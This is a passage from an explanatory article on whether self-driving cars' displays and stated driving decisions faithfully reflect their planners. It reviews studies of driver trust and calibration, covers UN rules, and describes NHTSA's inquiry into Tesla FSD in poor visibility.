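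A planner can't learn to follow such decisions from ordinary recordings, because each scene comes with only one decision and one path, so it can learn the path from the scene and ignore the decision. The researchers therefore calculated the paths that other decisions would have produced in the same scene, keeping the route but changing the speed. They discarded any that led to a collision or broke a traffic rule. They then trained the planner on the same images with up to four different correct paths, so it needed the decision to determine which one to produce.

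When the researchers forced a different decision on the trained planner, its path followed that decision in at least 99 percent of frames, compared with 27 to 30 percent for MindDrive. The images stayed the same, so the decision was influencing the path. When trained without the alternative paths, the planner followed every forced decision in only 32.4 percent of frames. On ten simulated routes, the stated decision and the planned path disagreed in 1.8 percent of frames, compared with 80.1 percent for MindDrive.

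Training makes the planner very likely to follow the stated decisions, but nothing guarantees that it will while the car drives. The decisions also cover only speed, so they can't explain why the car steers around something. A passenger reading them on a screen would often see the car do something else, because the model keeps making new plans. In 52.4 percent of frames, the car's motion over the next 2.5 seconds didn't match the stated decision.

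A planner that follows decisions closely also carries out bad ones. On recorded drives, 0.50 percent of Commit2Drive's planned paths led to a collision when the researchers supplied the correct decision, and 1.31 percent did when an earlier version of the model made the decision. For the planner trained without the alternative paths, which follows decisions less closely, the figures were 1.08 and 1.16 percent, so the quality of the decision affected its collision rate less. Its slightly lower collision rate with the model's own decisions comes from a single training run and may be chance.

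When MindDrive's words and path disagreed on recorded drives, the words were wrong in 71 percent of cases and the path in 13 percent, so forcing the path to follow the words would often have made the driving worse. Zhang and colleagues instead trained new decisions on what an expert driver did next. The system also rules out keeping speed or accelerating when its perception detects a red light for the car's lane, but this protection fails if perception misses the light.

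Even if the car always followed the model's stated decision, that would make only the decision faithful, and a driver also wants to know the reason for it. On the street with the van, "slow down to 25 km/h" would correctly describe what determined the car's speed. But the model could have produced that decision because of the van, the pedestrian or both. To find out, a tester would have to remove the pedestrian from both the images and the list of perceived objects that the model receives as text, and see whether the decision changed.

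## Does the display help people supervise the car, or mislead them?

Even a perfectly faithful message is useful only if it helps the person reading it supervise the car better. Most experiments on displays ask people whether they trust the car more with a display than without one, instead of measuring how well they supervise it. More trust is an improvement only if the car is reliable enough to justify it.

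### Trust that matches the car

Researchers call a driver's trust calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's reliability. A driver who trusts the system too little takes over unnecessarily or never switches it on, while one who trusts it too much stops watching the road.

Suppose a car handles 99 percent of difficult moments correctly in clear weather but only 80 percent in glare, and one difficult moment in twenty involves glare. These figures are invented. Its overall success rate is

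0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.80 ≈ 0.98

If a car succeeds 98 percent of the time overall but only 80 percent of the time in glare, a driver who always expects 98 percent is right on average but trusts the car too much in glare. A display that lowered the driver's trust only in glare would help a lot, while one that raised it everywhere would do some harm. But the harmful display may score higher in a survey that asks drivers after the trip how much they trust the car.

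### The case for a display

A display can show the driver that the car has missed something. If a pedestrian is visible through the windscreen but not on the screen, the driver can take over before the car reaches them. This warning is less reliable the more often the screen leaves out people the car has detected.

Suppose that out of 1,000 pedestrians, the car fails to detect one, and the screen omits another 20 that the car did detect, because of a delay or a high confidence threshold. The driver will notice 21 pedestrians missing from the screen, but the car will have missed only one of them. Taking over every time is safe but tiring, and a driver who stops doing so after a dozen false alarms may not take over for the pedestrian the car failed to detect.

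A display can also teach drivers the system's limits. Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, review two earlier experiments that showed drivers the car's level of uncertainty. Beller and colleagues used a simple human-like symbol, which increased trust and situation awareness (people's grasp of what is happening around them). Helldin and colleagues used a row of bars, and their drivers took control sooner but trusted the automation less.

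Of the two results, Helldin's is more encouraging for supervision, even though trust fell. A driver should trust the car less and be quicker to take over when it is close to its limits. But the driver can't tell from a row of bars whether the problem is a hidden cyclist or a worn lane line.

A display can make the ride more comfortable for passengers, who have nothing to supervise. In *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations* (2021), Colley, Krauß and colleagues used virtual reality to compare four displays with having no display. All four increased trust and perceived safety. They hardly differed from one another, but a study of 20 people could easily miss a moderate difference. In *Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving* (2017), Häuslschmid and colleagues found that a miniature picture of the surroundings increased trust more than a simulated chauffeur did.

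It is harder to judge whether people should stay comfortable after a fault. *Effect of Visualization of Pedestrian Intention Recognition* describes a simulator experiment by Kraus and colleagues in which people's trust fell after a malfunction if the system had told them little about itself, but not if it had been transparent. That steady trust was appropriate if the transparent system had taught people to expect such faults, but if it had only reassured them, they should have trusted it less afterwards.

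### The same drive with eight different pictures

*Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022) tested which parts of a display change people's opinion of the car. The researchers showed 216 people in the United States a video of a drive through the busy centre of Ulm, Germany, and asked them to imagine that the car was driving itself. Each person saw one of eight versions, made by switching three overlays on or off. One overlay coloured in the people, vehicles and signs that a neural network had detected. Another showed predictions of what pedestrians and other vehicles would do, and the third showed the car's planned path.

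The table gives the clearest effects of adding an overlay. The last column is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of people's answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Overlay and measure | Without | With | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned path: trust (1 to 5) | 3.54 | 3.11 | 0.43 |
| Predictions: mental workload (1 to 20) | 9.89 | 12.40 | 0.48 |
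| Predictions: belief that the car recognises all pedestrians (1 to 7) | 5.65 | 4.51 | 0.72 |
| Predictions: visual clutter (1 to 7) | 2.53 | 4.16 | 0.91 |

Showing the planned path lowered trust, which is surprising because the path is the part of a display that a driver can check most easily. The 2026 review by Colley and colleagues cites what appears to be this same experiment as evidence that the path raised trust, the reverse of the published result. The researchers also tested dozens of outcomes, and no two of the eight versions differed reliably in trust when compared directly. The effects of the predictions on clutter and on judged recognition are larger and more convincing.

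The car drove identically in every version, so the display alone changed people's opinion of how well it recognised pedestrians. The researchers concluded that people who disliked the display also thought less of the car. An attractive display could likewise raise people's opinion of the car without the car driving any better. This is a concern with a display as polished as Reality View, though the experiment didn't include a lifelike scene.

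The participants also seem to have trusted the car too much. Those who didn't see the predictions tended to agree that the car recognises all pedestrians perfectly in every situation (an average of 5.65 out of 7), although one short video can't justify that belief.

### "Drawn" and "not drawn"

Colley and colleagues designed their 2022 overlays on the assumption that if the car doesn't draw an object, people will think it hasn't detected that object. Their results neither confirm nor refute this. Colouring in the detected objects had no significant overall effect on how many pedestrians people thought the car recognised. But people without this overlay saw no coloured objects at all, so no particular pedestrian stood out as missing. The assumption matters more when a screen draws only some of the objects, such as three pedestrians out of four. Waymo's riders became anxious when their screen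 showed vehicles but no traffic cones.

The opposite mistake is to assume that the car will respond to everything it draws. This is more dangerous because it gives the driver a reason to wait for the car to make room, which it may not do, as in the tests that erased pedestrians from camera images.

People can wait too long to take over even without a screen to reassure them. In a 2018 test-track study, Trent Victor and colleagues had people supervise a car that drove very reliably until it met an obstacle it would not avoid. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed even though they were looking at the obstacle. The researchers had told them about the system's limits, but the drivers had come to expect the car to act. Highlighting the obstacle on a screen could strengthen that expectation.

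### What passengers made of the car's mistakes

*A Transparency Paradox* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) studied how passengers react when a car's explanations reveal its errors. Wearing a virtual-reality headset, 39 people each took three simulated rides of about four minutes. During each ride, a voice announced nearby road users and explained the car's actions.

On one ride, the explanations were vague. The voice called every car, bicycle and motorbike a "vehicle", and every traffic light a "traffic sign", so passengers couldn't tell whether the car had identified anything correctly. On the other two rides, the explanations were detailed. One ride had a single wrong explanation out of 22, in which the car mistook another car for a van. The other had 12 wrong out of 24. For example, the voice said the car was stopping for a cyclist when a pedestrian was crossing.

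The errors never affected the driving. The car obeyed traffic rules and avoided collisions on all three rides. After each ride, passengers rated their feelings from 1 to 7. They could also press a button during the ride whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

| Average result | Vague | Detailed, 1 wrong | Detailed, 12 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
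| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Raising the number of errors from 1 to 12 lowered perceived safety and increased anxiety, both by about 0.8 on the same effect-size scale as before. People reliably wanted to take over more with 12 errors than with vague explanations (an effect of about 0.6), but the difference between the detailed rides with 1 and 12 errors could easily be chance. The researchers also say in their abstract that vague explanations made people feel less safe, but their own comparisons don't support this, because the vague ride scored almost the same as the detailed ride with one error.

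These results suggest that a company could keep passengers calm by having its cars use general terms like "vehicle" and "road user", but this would hide the errors without fixing them. The errors were harmless only because the researchers designed the rides that way, and passengers couldn't have known this. If a real car misnamed half of what it responded to, a sensible supervisor would trust it less.

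In the experiment's scenario, the wrong explanations were also faithful, because the car had misidentified the pedestrian as a cyclist and said it was stopping for a cyclist. If the company had taken the explanations from a separate, more accurate network, the voice would have said "pedestrian", and the passengers would probably have felt safer. But the voice would no longer have revealed the driving system's mistake.

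The researchers also tracked where passengers looked and compared their gaze with that of a researcher who kept watching the lane and the road users that mattered. The average distance between the two gazes was 7.66 with one error and 3.20 with 12. Passengers looked at the road more like a careful observer when the car was often wrong. One passenger wanted to look at the buildings but kept checking that the car was making the right decisions. The comparison relies on one researcher's gaze and on rides along different routes, so it is only suggestive. A questionnaire could still mislead a designer, because the ride that passengers liked least may have made them the most attentive.

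### Reasons that say nothing

A message such as "adjusting speed for road conditions" sounds like a reason but would be true of nearly any slowdown. Psychologists call such reasons placebic. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a photocopier to let them go first. When the request was small, 60 percent agreed if given no reason, 94 percent if given a real reason (being in a rush), and 93 percent if given the empty reason "because I have to make copies". When the request was for more copies, the empty reason worked no better than none, with 24 percent agreeing in each case, compared with 42 percent for the real reason.

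Malin Eiband and colleagues tried the same idea on software in 2019. Thirty people used a program that recommended food and gave them either no explanations, empty ones or real ones. They trusted it about as much with empty explanations as with real ones.

Neither experiment involved cars. The photocopier result suggests that people examine reasons more carefully when more is at stake, so a driver who has just felt the car brake hard may well examine the reason it gives. But most of a car's messages accompany minor events, and a driver who has accepted fifty of them without thinking may accept the next one too.

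An earlier report on the simulated rides, *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023), cites the finding on placebo explanations as a reason for leaving out a ride without explanations. The researchers took it as established that explanations have positive effects. But without such a ride, their experiment can't show whether the vague explanations helped passengers.

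In a 2024 simulated driving study, Robert Kaufman and colleagues tested how 232 people responded to wrong explanations from a self-driving car. The errors made people less comfortable relying on the car and less confident in its driving, even though the driving was identical. So people do trust a car less when they notice errors in its explanations, but the driver on the street with the van had no way to notice them.

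### Looking at the screen

A display can only help while the driver is looking at it, and looking at a central touchscreen means looking away from the road. At 108 km/h, a car travels 60 metres during a two-second glance. Jalopnik complained that Tesla's Reality View was giving drivers something to watch instead of the road.

In a 2021 study, Alberto Morando and colleagues analysed 290 occasions on which Tesla drivers switched off Autopilot during ordinary motorway journeys. The drivers looked at the road less and took longer glances away from it with Autopilot on than after switching to manual driving. The researchers weren't studying the picture of the surroundings, and drivers also use the touchscreen for music and navigation, so the picture may have had little to do with the difference. But a more entertaining picture would compete for the attention of drivers who were already looking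 at the road less.

Designers can put the information closer to where drivers should be looking. The overlays in the 2022 experiment were meant for the windscreen, where a highlight would appear over the pedestrian. A driver could then compare the highlight with the actual pedestrian without looking down. However, an overlay can also clutter the view, as the ratings for the predictions show.

A car can convey some information without a picture. Kunze and colleagues conveyed the car's uncertainty through a strip of light at the edge of the driver's vision and a vibrating seat, which left drivers free to watch the road, according to Colley and colleagues. Omeiza and colleagues report that this reduced the drivers' workload and improved their takeovers.

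### Displays designed to win trust

In their 2026 experiment, Colley and colleagues had an algorithm design the display by adjusting 16 settings, such as whether to show the planned path and how transparent to make the coloured objects. People watched a simulated ride, rated it, and then saw a new version based on their ratings, up to 20 times on the first day. The algorithm looked for designs that scored well on trust, predictability, perceived safety, acceptance and appearance, and that took little mental effort. It stopped early only if someone gave a perfect score on everything.

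The study had 74 participants and lasted three days. On the first day, ratings were similar no matter how the design was produced. For people whose displays the algorithm kept adjusting, the researchers report improvements on every measure over the following days.

This is a sensible way to make passengers comfortable, but the algorithm has no information about whether the trust is deserved. If hiding the car's uncertainty raises the ratings, the algorithm will learn to hide it. To aim for calibrated trust, the researchers would have to include situations the car handles badly and reward designs that lower people's trust in those situations.

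Choosing a design by asking drivers what they prefer can also lead to a less safe one. Colley and colleagues summarise an experiment by Koo and colleagues in which a car told drivers what it was doing, why, or both. Drivers trusted the car most when it told them only why. They drove most safely when it told them both, although telling them what it was doing risked overloading them.

### The comparison that is missing

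Most of these experiments compare a display with no display, or correct information with incorrect information. None compares two accurate displays where only one shows what drives the car's decisions. People may trust both equally because both match the street, so researchers would have to measure whether people can predict what the car does next.

In such an experiment, two groups could watch the same simulated drives, in which the car slows for vans and ignores pedestrians at the kerb. Both groups' screens would draw every object in the right place, but one would highlight the van and the other the pedestrian. Both groups would then see a new street with a pedestrian and no van, and predict whether the car will slow down. If the highlights affect what people learn, the group that saw the van highlighted should predict more accurately.

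If 70 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other predicted correctly, researchers would need about 93 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is fewer people in total than watched the Ulm video. A second stage in a driving simulator could measure how long participants wait before braking.

Some recent studies already use the necessary equipment. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) describes two simulator studies that recorded drivers' eye movements and their responses to takeover requests, in which the car tells the driver to resume control. The studies varied where the warning appeared and how much time it gave the driver. In one, the car stopped by itself if the driver didn't respond, for example 30 metres before a construction site. But both studies tested warnings rather than pictures of the car's surroundings.

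In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) examined how displaying a car's uncertainty affects users' perceptions over time. A display's faithfulness might matter more over weeks than in a single session, because drivers have time to form habits around what the screen highlights.

None of these experiments used a generated, lifelike street like Reality View. Researchers could test its effect by showing people the same drives with either plain grey boxes or realistic scenery. If people who saw the realistic scenery trusted the car more but predicted its behaviour no better, the extra trust would come from the display's realistic look.

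### What the rules require

UN Regulation No. 171 covers systems that steer the car and control its speed while the driver remains responsible. It applies in Europe and in other countries that have adopted it, but not in the United States. The car must indicate to the driver whether the system is active or on standby, and warn the driver when the system detects that it has reached its limits or needs the driver to act. The car must also monitor whether drivers are paying attention and warn them if they look away for too long. Manufacturers must design the system so that drivers don't rely on it too much.

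These rules bear on displays in a general way, since a misleading screen could encourage drivers to rely too much on the system. But the regulation doesn't include a test of whether the objects a screen highlights are the ones that influenced the car's decision. A car could meet the specific requirements with a status light and clear warnings, without showing a picture of the street.

Rules for cars that drive without constant supervision also focus on what the user needs to know and do, rather than on whether the display matches the planner's reasons. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that drive in motorway lanes and hand control back to the driver when necessary. The car must show whether the system is active, and it must normally give the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before it begins to stop by itself. The UN's newer rules for automated driving systems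 require manufacturers to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe. A manufacturer could include evidence about its display in the safety case.

### The US inquiry into poor visibility

The United States has no equivalent of Regulation No. 171, but its regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can investigate defects and seek recalls. Since October 2024, it has been investigating whether FSD warns drivers properly when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage of the investigation in March 2026, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal.

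In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD either failed to detect impaired visibility or didn't alert the driver until immediately before the crash. While examining Tesla's responses, NHTSA found further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since updated the software that detects impaired cameras. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

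A screen can show the same empty lane when the road is clear and when sun glare keeps the camera from detecting a vehicle ahead. If the planner has no information about that vehicle either, the display accurately shows why the car isn't braking, but the driver still needs a separate warning that the cameras can't be relied on.

NHTSA then moved the case to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it can seek a recall. It estimates that the analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asked for Tesla's assessment of how well customers understand what FSD can do in poor visibility, and whether public statements such as Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" are consistent with the system's design.

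For each crash, Tesla must supply recreations of what the screen would have shown just before and during the incident, along with drawings of the car's planned path and the relevant road users. Investigators could use these to check whether the screen showed a lane as empty when a vehicle was in it, and whether the planned path took that vehicle into account. To find out whether an object influenced the path, they would still need Tesla to rerun the software with that object removed.

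Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for 8 of the 24 requests, including the screen recreations and the full list of alerts that drivers receive. Tesla still had to answer the question about the yellow alert by the August deadline. No recall had followed by early December 2026.
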